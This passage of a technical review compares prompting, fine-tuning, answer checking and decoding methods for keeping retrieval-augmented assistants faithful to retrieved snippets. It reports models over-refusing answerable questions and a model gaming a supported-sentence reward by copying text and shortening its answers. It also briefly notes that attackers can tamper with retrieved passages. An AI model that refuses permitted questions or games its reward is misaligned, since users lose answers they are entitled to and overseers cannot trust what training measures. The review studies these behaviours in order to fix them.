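| Qwen 2.5 7B | FRONT | 574 | 245 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Trust-Align | 436 | 128 |

When prompted, Llama refused nearly every question and Qwen answered nearly every one. Trust-Align corrected both problems. The trained models also answered less often on two other question sets with fewer answerable questions, so they had learned more than a fixed refusal rate. But compared with prompting, Trust-Align made Qwen refuse 158 more answerable questions and only 151 more unanswerable ones.

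The models needed refusal examples to learn to decline. When Song and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training data, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B answered all 948 test questions. The training objective mattered much less. Llama 3 8B scored 66.1 out of 100 on refusal with supervised fine-tuning alone and 65.5 with preference training. This supports the view that Joren and colleagues' Mistral models failed because of their data, although Trust-Align also used far more data.

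The third attempt, *Honest AI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used training labels that did not depend on the snippets. It was an entry in a 2024 competition organised by Meta, which gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat after changing most of the training answers to "i don't know". They kept the original answers only for comparisons, yes-or-no questions and questions with a false premise, on the theory that the model could learn which questions were hard.

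The model answered 15.2% of 323 questions correctly and 5.6% incorrectly, and declined the other 79.3%. For example, it replied "i don't know" when asked which 2010 film Christopher Nolan directed. Its score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was still a respectable 0.096, compared with 0 for refusing every question. In the team's early tests on finance questions, Llama 3 8B with retrieval but no task-specific fine-tuning answered 34% correctly and 66% incorrectly, for a score of −0.32.

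Chen and colleagues later sent film questions to a model that used the search results. On 300 questions, this gave about eight more right answers and four more wrong ones.

### False answers against needless refusals

The competition's scoring treats a wrong answer and a lost good answer as equally bad, but a shop may consider one worse than the other. In a made-up example, a shop gets 1,000 questions, 800 with sufficient snippets and 200 without, and can choose among three assistants.

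| Assistant | False answers | Needless refusals | False answers avoided | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 120 | 10 | – | – |
| Moderate | 60 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Strict | 20 | 160 | 100 | 150 |

The last two columns compare each assistant with the lenient one. Moving from the moderate assistant to the strict one avoids 40 more false answers but loses 120 more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false answer harms the shop more than three times as much as a needless refusal. A wrong returns date might well do that much harm, since the customer could miss the deadline, but a wrong answer about the colour of the box probably wouldn't.

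A refusal rate that suits a poor retriever can be far too high once the shop fixes its search. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions lacked sufficient snippets and each assistant kept the same error rates, the strict assistant would give only 10 fewer false answers than the moderate one, but also about 140 fewer good ones. It would then be the better choice only if a false answer did more than about 14 times as much harm as the loss of a good one.

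The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Let p be the probability that the answer is good, and c the cost of a false answer relative to a lost good one. Answering has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and refusing has an expected cost of p, so the assistant should answer when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c is 1, as in the competition, and 75% when c is 3. Neither an instruction nor fine-tuning gives the shop a number to compare with this threshold.

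### Checking the answer instead

A separate check can supply that number without changing the model. Joren and colleagues built one from two signals: the model's own confidence in its answer, and a label for whether the snippets are sufficient. For open models, they estimated confidence by sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A 24-billion-parameter model called FLAMe supplied the label. A simple regression then combined them:

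score = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficient)

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the b values are estimated from examples with known outcomes. The system abstains when the score is below a threshold that the system's owner can adjust.

Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the HotPotQA questions it answered by more than 10% at the strictest settings, compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label made no difference for Gemma on Musique. The researchers chose not to make the models abstain every time the snippets were insufficient, because models often answer those questions correctly from memory. That reason doesn't apply to a shop that wants only answers supported by the snippets.

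Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, check the answer itself against the snippets. The model first writes an answer, such as "21 days". A checker then takes the statement 'The answer to the question "How long do I have to return a kettle?" is "21 days"' and estimates whether each snippet supports it. The highest estimate becomes the score. For the smaller models, the checker was a separate model with under a billion parameters, and the larger ones checked their own answers. Filice and colleagues measured

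precision = supported answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = supported answers accepted / questions with sufficient context

Recall falls when the checker rejects a good answer and when the model fails to write one. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
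| Prompt to reply "DONT KNOW" | 29.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| The same, with reasoning and two examples | 54.7 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| Reasoned answer, no check | 56.7 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Reasoned answer, snippets judged first | 56.9 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Reasoned answer, checked afterwards | 59.0 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Checking afterwards scored highest in every column, but often narrowly. Most of the improvement in the smallest model came from reasoning and worked examples, and the check added only 2.3 points. In the two largest models, the plain prompt scored within about a point of the best method. The comparison also slightly favors the check, because the researchers report its F1 at whichever threshold worked best.

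The adjustable threshold is the stronger argument for checking. When Filice and colleagues replaced the sufficiency label in Joren and colleagues' method with their own check, the trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions answered improved in all ten comparisons. Judging one specific answer seems to be easier than judging whether any answer exists.

A system that rejects an answer doesn't have to refuse the question. Filice and colleagues tried passing such questions to a larger model, which raised accuracy. They also tried answering them from memory, which helped on medical questions but would bring back the shop's "30 days". The shop could pass them to its staff instead. All of these tests used short answers found in a single passage. In a longer reply, the check would have to cover each claim separately.

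## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same tests

Few studies test both prompting and fine-tuning on the same model with the same questions. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It applied seven techniques to 11 language models and varied whether the accompanying text was correct, contradicted the model's memory or was irrelevant.

### How CUB works

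The models are GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Qwen 2.5 at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), each with and without instruction tuning, and the paid-API models Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. There are seven techniques. Two are a better prompt and fine-tuning. A third, called "multi-agent", has the model judge whether the text is relevant, then check its answer against the text. Two others switch off attention heads, as Jin and colleagues did, and the remaining two are decoding methods, which adjust the probabilities of the next token as the model writes.

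The questions come from three datasets:

- CounterFact has 2,499 unfinished sentences, such as "The White Stripes originated in", each with a one-sentence text. The gold (correct) text names Detroit, the conflicting one names Bristol, and the irrelevant one is about where a Japanese comic was created.
- Natural Questions has 4,945 search queries with Wikipedia paragraphs. In the conflicting version, a language model has replaced the answer. The irrelevant paragraph comes from the same page and resembles the question closely.
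- DRUID has 4,302 claims examined by fact-checkers, with evidence from the web. The model answers "True", "False" or "None", where "None" means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The main measure is the binary context-utilisation score, or BCU. Each answer gets 1 or 0:

BCU = 1 if the model gives the text's answer, for gold and conflicting text

BCU = 1 if the model gives the answer it gave with no text, for irrelevant text

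On conflicting text from the first two datasets, the average BCU is the context-following rate. The scoring is reversed for irrelevant text, which the model is expected to ignore. This is reasonable for a general assistant but wrong for the shop. If the retriever returned only the phone page, an assistant that answered "30 days" from memory would score 1, and one that said it couldn't find the returns period would score 0.

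DRUID's "conflicting" label covers evidence that doesn't match the fact-checkers' verdict. In about 84% of these cases the evidence is insufficient and the right answer is "None", so this part of CUB mostly tests whether a model abstains. Some labels are also debatable. For example, one article says HPV vaccines are expected to reduce cervical cancer, but "None" is marked as the right answer to the claim that they increase it.

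### A fitted prompt against general training

Hagström and colleagues collected about 12 prompts for each dataset, half written by people and half by language models, mainly ChatGPT. For each model and dataset, the researchers kept the prompt with the highest average BCU on 198 held-out examples. In several cases the default prompt scored highest, so the prompting method changed nothing.

The fine-tuned models never trained on the three test datasets. Their training examples came from SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA (70% together), the fact-checking set AVeriTeC (15%) and the sentence-completion set DynamicQA (15%). The tasks resembled those in the test, but the questions and documents differed. Only about 6% of the examples had a counterfactual document. When the document was irrelevant, the training target was the model's remembered answer, as in KAFT.

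This gives prompting an advantage, because the researchers tailored the prompt, but not the training, to each test. CUB shows what general training in using documents achieves, but not how much a team would gain by training on its own pipeline.

### What CUB found

The table shows average BCU, in percent, for the eight models tested with both prompting and fine-tuning. It leaves out irrelevant text in DRUID, of which there are only about 17 examples.

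| Dataset and text | Untreated | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, gold | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CounterFact, conflicting | 48 | 97 | 70 |
| CounterFact, irrelevant | 84 | 74 | 85 |
| Natural Questions, gold | 65 | 67 | 63 |
| Natural Questions, conflicting | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| Natural Questions, irrelevant | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| DRUID, gold | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| DRUID, conflicting | 30 | 29 | 12 |

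Hagström and colleagues write that prompting and fine-tuning both brought scores on CounterFact's conflicts close to perfect, but their detailed results support this only for prompting. With the best prompt, each of the eight models followed at least 94% of the false sentences. The fine-tuned models followed between 18.0% and 93.2%.

Prompting's gains on CounterFact look large partly because the default prompt was weak. It was a bare sentence to complete, with no instruction. GPT-4.1 mini followed 2.6% of the false sentences with that prompt and 100% with a better one. The researchers acknowledge that some techniques may only repair a poor prompt.

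The default prompts for the other two datasets already contained an instruction and two worked examples, and neither remedy had much effect on them. On Natural Questions, each raised the average across the three kinds of text by about 2 points. The small average gain from fine-tuning combines clearly different results, shown below for the overall Natural Questions score.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Untreated | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
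|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 35.8 | 51.1 | 48.8 |
| 7B, base | 54.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| 32B, base | 61.2 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 53.7 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 57.4 | 57.2 | 53.5 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 |

Fine-tuning improved all three base models, and the fine-tuned 7B model scored slightly higher than the 32B model without fine-tuning. This could save a lot of money for a company that pays for its own hardware. But fine-tuning lowered the score of every instruction-tuned model, the kind most people would start from when building an assistant. These models could already follow the default instruction, so they had less to learn from general training.

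Fine-tuning did worst on DRUID's conflicting evidence, where the average fell from 30% to 12%, while the best prompt left it almost unchanged. The training examples probably contributed to the drop, since they taught models to answer from memory when a text was irrelevant instead of declining to answer.

Hagström and colleagues conclude that prompting works more consistently across kinds of text than most other techniques. That holds for Natural Questions and DRUID, but not always for CounterFact. The prompt that raised the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B's score on false sentences from 25.9 to 98.6% also lowered its score on irrelevant ones from 84.5 to 35.3%. A prompt that strongly pushes a model to rely on the text can also make it use irrelevant text.

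### Following relevant text and ignoring the rest

To show this trade-off, the researchers gave each combination of model and technique two scores. Faithfulness is the average BCU on gold and conflicting text, and robustness is the BCU on irrelevant text. They listed the combinations that no other combination beat on both scores. The table shows these combinations for Natural Questions and includes Qwen 32B with no technique applied for comparison.

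| Model and technique | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 32B instruction-tuned, ACD decoding | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 32B, ACD decoding | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 7B instruction-tuned, multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 32B, untreated | 72.0 | 39.7 |

When the paragraph contained an answer, the fine-tuned Qwen 32B gave that answer about three times out of four, which is the measure of faithfulness. When the paragraph was irrelevant, it kept its original answer less than half the time, which is the measure of robustness. Fine-tuning raised faithfulness by 2.2 points and robustness by 6.6. The multi-agent method scored 15 points lower than the fine-tuned model on faithfulness and 27 points higher on robustness.

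The list seems to cover only the open models, since it omits GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent method, which scored 63.9 for faithfulness and 76.0 for robustness and beat the last listed combination on both. The robustness scores may also be too low, because some of the paragraphs classed as irrelevant may have contained the correct answer. In 14% of the cases with irrelevant paragraphs, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the paragraph.

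For the shop, faithfulness is the more useful column, because the robustness score rewards answers from memory.

### Other tests of both remedies

An older comparison favours fine-tuning much more strongly. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced AGREE, which trains a model to cite a retrieved passage for each sentence and to flag sentences that no passage supports. The training used no human-written answers. Instead, the model wrote several answers to each of 4,500 questions, a checking model matched the sentences to passages, and the best-supported answer became the training target.

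In tests with Google's text-bison and Llama 2 13B, the fine-tuning method AGREE had higher citation recall than a prompt containing worked examples. Citation recall, the main measure, is roughly the share of sentences that their cited passages support. On questions from a company's customer support, which were not in the training data, recall rose from 30.2% with the prompt to 55.8% with AGREE in text-bison, and from 30.6% to 50.6% in Llama. On the four public datasets, recall was 5 to 37 points higher with AGREE.

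Part of the gap arose because the prompted models sometimes put citations in the wrong place. The same checking model chose the training answers and graded the test, which may have favoured AGREE. The answers themselves were hardly more accurate, and on one dataset Llama's score fell from 21.0 to 17.1%. Still, the customer-support result is good evidence that a model can learn to support its sentences using one set of documents and then do the same with another set. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so the size of the gap is probably a poor guide to how current models would compare.

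In Minder and colleagues' more recent test, by contrast, ten worked examples did nearly as well as fine-tuning on questions like those in training.

Palnikov and Gavrilova's *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) comes closest to the shop's situation. They built an assistant for the documentation of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and trained and tested it with the same documents and retriever. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B in 20 ways on 3,614 questions.

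Even fine-tuning on the target pipeline improved the 8B model only slightly. On 785 new questions, its best version scored 0.617 for word overlap with the correct answers, up from 0.595. The best 3B version scored 0.597, about the same as the untuned 8B model, while using 9 GB less memory. Word overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, though, and the versions with the highest overlap often didn't give the best-supported answers. The main comparison also used a neutral prompt, without an instruction to answer only from the documents, so it doesn't show the gain over a prompt with that instruction.

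For long answers, the result depends heavily on what the training rewards. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four models with reinforcement learning and tested them on five collections of questions, using the same prompt before and after training. When they rewarded Qwen3.5 9B for the share of its sentences that were supported, it learned to copy. On one collection, the copied share of its text rose from 39 to 73%, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of correct answers they contained fell from 45.5 to 27.6%. When they added a penalty for copying, the model refused about 65% of the questions in that collection.

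The paper's own method gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add something to what the question already says. In every model and collection, it lowered the percentage of sentences written by the model itself that were unsupported. The average fell from 17.9 to 10.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.7 to 2.9% in the newer Qwen3.5 9B, and the answers contained more supported sentences. Human assessors who checked Llama's answers to 250 questions found a similar drop, from 33.2 to 24.8%.

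This is better evidence for fine-tuning than CUB provides, because it concerns whole answers and the starting models were already instruction-tuned. But the newer model had much less to gain, under 2 percentage points. The method also made the models refuse less often, even on questions the passages didn't answer, so the shop would need to add training on when to decline.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on GPT-4o mini, which LinkedIn chose not to fine-tune. Its prompts instruct it to prefer retrieved articles over what it learned in training, and software keeps generating and testing new versions of those prompts. On 100 past support conversations, 5.3% of the answers from a standard retrieval system contained an unsupported claim, compared with less than 0.1% for the full assistant.

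The assistant differs from the standard system in more than its prompt, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the instruction alone. The judge was GPT-4.1, and in a separate check the evaluation method agreed with human labels 87% of the time, which is not accurate enough to confirm a rate as low as 0.1%. There was also no fine-tuned version for comparison. Still, the result suggests that a well-built system can be quite faithful to retrieved evidence without any change to the model's weights.

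### What each remedy costs

An evidence-only instruction costs almost nothing to run, but finding a good prompt can take work. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that one round of manual prompt changes for a single line of business could take weeks, so they automated the process. The shop would also need test questions with known answers to tell whether a new wording had helped.

Worked examples cost more because the model processes them with every question. In the test by Ye and colleagues, the prompt with examples was about 2,800 tokens per question, compared with 1,210 for the fine-tuned model. If a small shop answered 100,000 questions a month and paid, say, $0.50 per million tokens, the extra text would cost about $80 a month, much less than building a training set.

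Fine-tuning can require very little computation. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained to write maintenance reports from a record of sensor findings. Training on 498 examples written by Claude Opus 4.6 took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Preparing good examples is usually the larger part of the work in fine-tuning. For the Kubernetes assistant, one of the researchers checked 5,467 question-answer pairs by hand, rejected 323 and edited about a fifth of the rest. At two minutes per pair, this would take around 180 hours. AGREE avoids most of this labour by having a model select the answers, but the quality of the training data then depends on that model.

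Training the retriever as well as the answering model complicates fine-tuning. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compared training the two separately, together and in two phases. All the strategies improved answers by about the same amount, but they needed significantly different amounts of computing. The best choice depended partly on whether the training examples identified the right document for each question. A team with such labels may therefore be able to use a strategy that needs less computing without losing accuracy.

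Wang, Tu and colleagues rejected fine-tuning because support information changes too quickly for repeated training. That objection is weaker when training teaches a model to use whatever policy it is given, since the skill should still work if a period in the policy changes from 14 days to 21. A new retriever is a harder case because it may return different distractors, and none of these studies measures how much of the benefit of fine-tuning would remain.

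Switching to a new model requires fine-tuning again, because the adjusted weights belong to the old one. Prompts transfer more easily but not perfectly. In CUB, different models often did best with different prompts, so the shop should test its prompt again after switching models.

Users can't fine-tune some models, and CUB has no fine-tuned results for Command A or the two GPT-4.1 models. But some models available only through an API can be fine-tuned. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned text-bison, which they describe as API-based. A team that depends on a commercial model should check whether the provider offers fine-tuning before collecting examples.

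### Adjusting the probabilities instead

Decoding methods change neither the instruction nor the weights. The usual approach runs the model twice for each token, once with the snippets and once without, then favours tokens that the snippets made more likely. In Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, the adjusted score is

z_final = (1 + α) z_with − α z_without

where each z is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that with the snippets "14" scores 2.0 and "30" scores 2.5, while without them "14" scores 0.5 and "30" scores 3.0. The model would normally answer "30". With α at 1, "14" rises to 3.5 and "30" falls to 2.0.

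Older methods use one value of α for the whole answer. FIDES sets α separately for each token, based on signs inside the model that the snippets conflict with the model's memory, so it adjusts "14" much more than "of" or "the". On Natural Questions passages with swapped names or numbers, Llama 3 8B followed the edited passage 70.2% of the time with ordinary decoding, 81.6% with an older method called CAD and 88.2% with FIDES.

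These gains don't always carry over to larger models. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested decoding methods against a prompt on two large models. The models chose between a remembered answer and a contradicting one in a text. Scores are out of 100 and give more weight to harder conflicts. The results below are for MuSiQue questions.

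| Method | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Prompt | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| CAD decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| COIECD decoding | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| Two fine-tuned small models | 66.7 | 89.3 |

The prompt helped both models by a similar amount, while CAD helped only Qwen. The method in the last row combines fine-tuning with decoding. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one small model to follow the text and another to follow its memory, then added the difference between their scores to the large model's scores. This leaves the large model's weights unchanged but requires running three models for every token. All three must share a vocabulary, and the method needs access to the large model's scores, which many commercial interfaces don't provide in full.

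FIDES needs even more access to the model because it uses the model's internal state as well as its output. Most of the method's overhead comes from running the model twice. Like an evidence-only instruction, it also makes the model follow documents even when they are wrong.

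## What fine-tuning can make worse

A fine-tuned model can answer more questions correctly while relying less on the retrieved snippets. One likely cause is that the model can answer training questions from either memory or the text, as in Goyal and colleagues' Einstein example.

### When recall and reading earn the same reward

Suppose the shop accepts lamps back within 30 days, and one training record pairs that question with the correct snippet. Let u be the support the model's memory gives to "30 days" and v the support the snippet gives it. The model answers "30 days" with probability σ(u + v), where σ is the logistic function used in the DPO loss. If somebody edits the snippet to 45 days, its support counts against the old answer, and the probability of "30 days" becomes σ(u − v). The numbers below are invented.

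| Model | Memory, u | Snippet, v | "30 days" with the real snippet | "30 days" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reads | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |
| Mostly recalls | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |

Training on the real snippet can't separate these two models, because the loss depends only on the sum of u and v.

This two-part model comes from *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Yale (2026). They also prove, more generally, that if every training question comes with only one document, then for any model that reads the documents there is another that ignores them and has exactly the same training loss. Adding a second example of each question, with a document that supports a different answer, removes the tie. A model that ignores the documents gives the same answer to both examples, so it gets at most one of them right, and its average loss can't fall below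 ln 2, or about 0.69.

The proof shows only that the reward permits recall, not that real models drift towards it.

### Better answers and weaker evidence

Xu and colleagues looked for that drift in on-policy distillation, a way of training a small "student" model with a larger "teacher". The student writes its own answer to a question about a document. At each token, the teacher receives the same question and document, plus what the student has written so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces the gap

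L = average over tokens of Σ p(v) log(p(v) / r(v))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v, p is the student's probability and r is the teacher's. A student that gives "30" a high probability where the teacher gives it a low one pays a large penalty.

The main student model was Qwen3-4B without instruction tuning, and the teacher was an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The questions came from QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about research papers on language processing. The training and test questions were about different papers, so the student could not do well by memorising training answers.

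For each test question, the researchers changed the one fact in the paper that determined the answer. They might change a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4, or "improves" to "degrades". They updated every other mention that depended on the fact, left the rest unchanged, and checked each pair of original and edited papers by hand. Three other versions of each paper served as controls. One paraphrased the key evidence, one added irrelevant paragraphs, and one removed the evidence.

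They define evidence bypass as keeping an originally correct answer after the document has changed to support another:

bypass rate = questions on which the model keeps its original answer after the edit / questions it answered correctly before the edit

The table gives results in percent. "Edited" is accuracy on the changed papers, where the new answer is correct. The last row shows results for the researchers' remedy.

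| Training | Original | Edited | Bypass | Abstained without evidence | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 | 65.4 |

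Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points and lowered it on the edited ones by 5.3. A team that tested only on unedited documents would see only the improvement. The student's accuracy also rose on the paraphrased papers, from 48.7 to 51.9%, and fell only when the evidence was changed or removed.

Each model's bypass rate counts only the questions that the model first got right, so the rates cover different sets of questions. Over all questions, the share on which the student gave the original answer to both versions rose from about 10% to about 19%.

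Every test prompt told the model to use only the supplied paper and to abstain if the evidence was missing. This instruction did not stop models from bypassing the paper, although student models without instruction tuning may follow such an instruction poorly.

The drift was largest where the student already preferred the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference before training, without showing the student the paper, and used it to split the questions into four groups. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest. Leftover clues in the edited papers, the weakness Xie and colleagues found in name-swapping, could explain some of this, although Xu and colleagues screened for them. The fall in supported claims also points to weaker use of the evidence.

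Training on answers alone raised bypass by 3.6 points, compared with 15.7 for distillation. It also improved the student's accuracy less, but this explains only part of the difference, because bypass rose by about 3 points for each point of accuracy gained in answer-only training and by about 4.6 in distillation.

The pattern also appeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter student model and on PeerQA, a set of questions from reviews of scientific papers. In all four combinations of student model and dataset, accuracy rose by 2.1 to 3.4 points on the original documents and fell by 2.6 to 5.3 points on the edited ones. These are small models answering questions about research papers, so the size of the effect in a commercial shop assistant could be quite different.

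Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can also make reasoning less faithful to the text, though the results were mixed. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes this way. Answers improved at every size, but the share of reasoning steps that the text supported fell from about 68% to 64% in the smallest model and by 1 to 2 points in the largest, while rising slightly in the middle one. Adding a reward for supported steps raised both measures at all three sizes. An answer-only reward is a poor guide to faithful reasoning because unsupported steps often still lead to right answers. In their hand-labelled test set, about half of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step ended in a correct answer.

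### Pairing each question with two documents

The remedy in the last row of the distillation table trains the student on both versions of each document. The teacher supervises the student's answer to each version, and a second loss makes the two answers change places when the document changes:

L_pair = Σ max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer))

The sum covers the two documents, s is the average log probability of an answer's tokens, and m is the required lead, which the researchers set at 0.2. Suppose the lamp snippet now gives 45 days, but the model scores "45 days" at −1.0 and "30 days" at −0.8. This document's loss is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.8, or 0.4, and it reaches zero only when "45 days" leads by at least 0.2. For the other document, "30 days" must lead by the same amount, so a model that prefers the same answer regardless of the document cannot bring both losses to zero.

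On QASPER, this remedy kept 85% of distillation's accuracy gain and recovered 66% of what distillation had lost on edited papers. Across the four combinations of student and dataset, it kept 80 to 85% of the gain and recovered 54 to 66% of the loss. The student still did worse than the untrained model on every measure of evidence use.

Showing the student both documents without the second loss cut bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers was only 38.5%, slightly below ordinary distillation. The student gave the original answers less often but did not give the new ones more often. Plain supervised training on the paired documents is a much simpler starting point for a team, and it did nearly as well as the full method, with 50.5% accuracy on original papers, 42.0% on edited ones and 25.3% bypass.

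Giving the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage containing the answer worked better than pairing. Accuracy reached 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%, all better than the untrained student's results. Xu and colleagues treat this as an idealised comparison because someone has to mark the passage. But their method for building document pairs starts from the same markings, so a team that can build the pairs could probably give the teacher this hint too.

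The same principle applies to teaching a model when to decline. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) warns that taking answerable and unanswerable examples from different sources can teach a model to recognise the source instead of checking the evidence. The shop could avoid this by including the kettle question in the training data twice, once with Snippet A and once without it. Even then, paired data may help only on questions like those in training, as was the case with Goyal and colleagues' counterfactual examples.

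### Fine-tuning without any snippets

*Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?* (Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader failure, in which fine-tuned models gave worse answers even on unedited documents. The researchers trained Llama 2 and a Mistral model on 200, 500 or 1,000 question-answer pairs from each of three collections: medical questions, Natural Questions and QASPER. They then put each model into a retrieval system that supplied five chunks of text per question. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness.

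The untuned models scored higher than the fine-tuned ones in almost every comparison. At best, fine-tuning produced a tie, at 4.87 for accuracy on Natural Questions. In the worst case, training Llama 2 on 200 pairs lowered its accuracy from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35. More data did not reliably help. On QASPER, going from 500 to 1,000 pairs lowered the Mistral model's accuracy from 4.04 to 3.28.

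The study's design probably explains much of this. The paper describes the training data as questions and answers and mentions no retrieved text in the training prompts. If there was none, the models learned to answer without snippets and were then tested on a task that depended on them. RAFT's comparison of training with and without documents showed how much this can hurt performance. In the Yale study, by contrast, answer-only training on QASPER included the papers, and accuracy on unedited papers rose slightly.

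The scoring may have widened the gap. Reference answers in these collections are often short, so a model trained on them will tend to write short answers, and a judge looking for thorough coverage will mark those down. In the worst case, completeness did fall much further than accuracy. Barnett and colleagues list other limitations, including small training sets, few training settings, and prompts and retrieval methods that varied within the system. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness separately.

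So the study is good evidence against fine-tuning without snippets but weak evidence against fine-tuning with them.

### The objection about false snippets

A model successfully trained to follow its snippets every time will also follow false ones. *In RAG We Trust?*, which studies tampering with retrieved text, makes the same point about a strict instruction. A model that never falls back on its memory has nothing to check an attacker's altered passage against. Xu and colleagues also caution that following edited documents should not be used as a universal test of trustworthiness.

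One response is to change the goal. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) defines situated faithfulness as answering correctly whether the supplied text is right or wrong:

SF = (accuracy with true text + accuracy with false text) / 2

A model can reach 100% accuracy when the retrieved text is true, but when the text is false it can do no better than it would from memory, because a wrong document doesn't help with a question the model can't already answer. If it can answer 30% of the questions unaided, its SF can't exceed (100 + 30)/2, or 65%. A shop assistant's training covers almost none of its shop's rules, so its limit is close to 50%. A model that follows every snippet already reaches that limit if it reads them perfectly.

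Where the model does know the subject, training can protect what it knows. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a form of GRPO that rewards answers for being true, whether or not the text supports them. It uses three kinds of answer:

- The model answers from the question alone.
- The model answers from the question and the retrieved text.
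- The method takes the answers written without the text and treats them as responses to the prompt that includes it.

Training compares the rewards of the last two kinds within one group. When the text is wrong and the model's memory is right, the remembered answer earns more reward, and training makes the model more likely to give it even with the misleading text in the prompt. The method also reduces the penalty for remembered answers that earn less reward. In one run, it had cut that penalty to 1% of its normal size by the eighth training step.

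The main tests used ConFiQA, Context-DPO's collection of edited facts. Context-DPO counts following an edited passage as success, but Knowledgeable-R1 counts it as failure. The table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's percentage accuracy, averaged over three question types.

| Method | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Text in the prompt, no training | 68.8 | 10.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8 | 22.6 |
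| Standard GRPO | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 |

Knowledgeable-R1 beat standard GRPO by about 13 points when the retrieved text was false, but scored about 1 point lower when it was true. The published gain of 22.89 points covers only questions that the model could already answer without any text. The trade-off can be adjusted. On one type of question, doubling the weight of the text-based answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0% with true text and lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% with false text.

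A model trained this way still usually accepted correct text that contradicted a mistaken memory. On two sets of questions that tested this, it answered correctly 69% and 73% of the time, within about 3 points of standard GRPO.

The larger weakness is that half of the training texts were false, far more than in most document collections. When only 1% of the training texts were false, the model's accuracy on one question type was 17.3% when it was given false text, compared with 14.3% for standard GRPO and 43.9% for the version trained when half were false. Because the result depends so heavily on the training mix, the model may mostly be learning how often to distrust its documents. The researchers instead take the 3-point gain over standard GRPO as a sign that it learns to tell reliable text from unreliable text.

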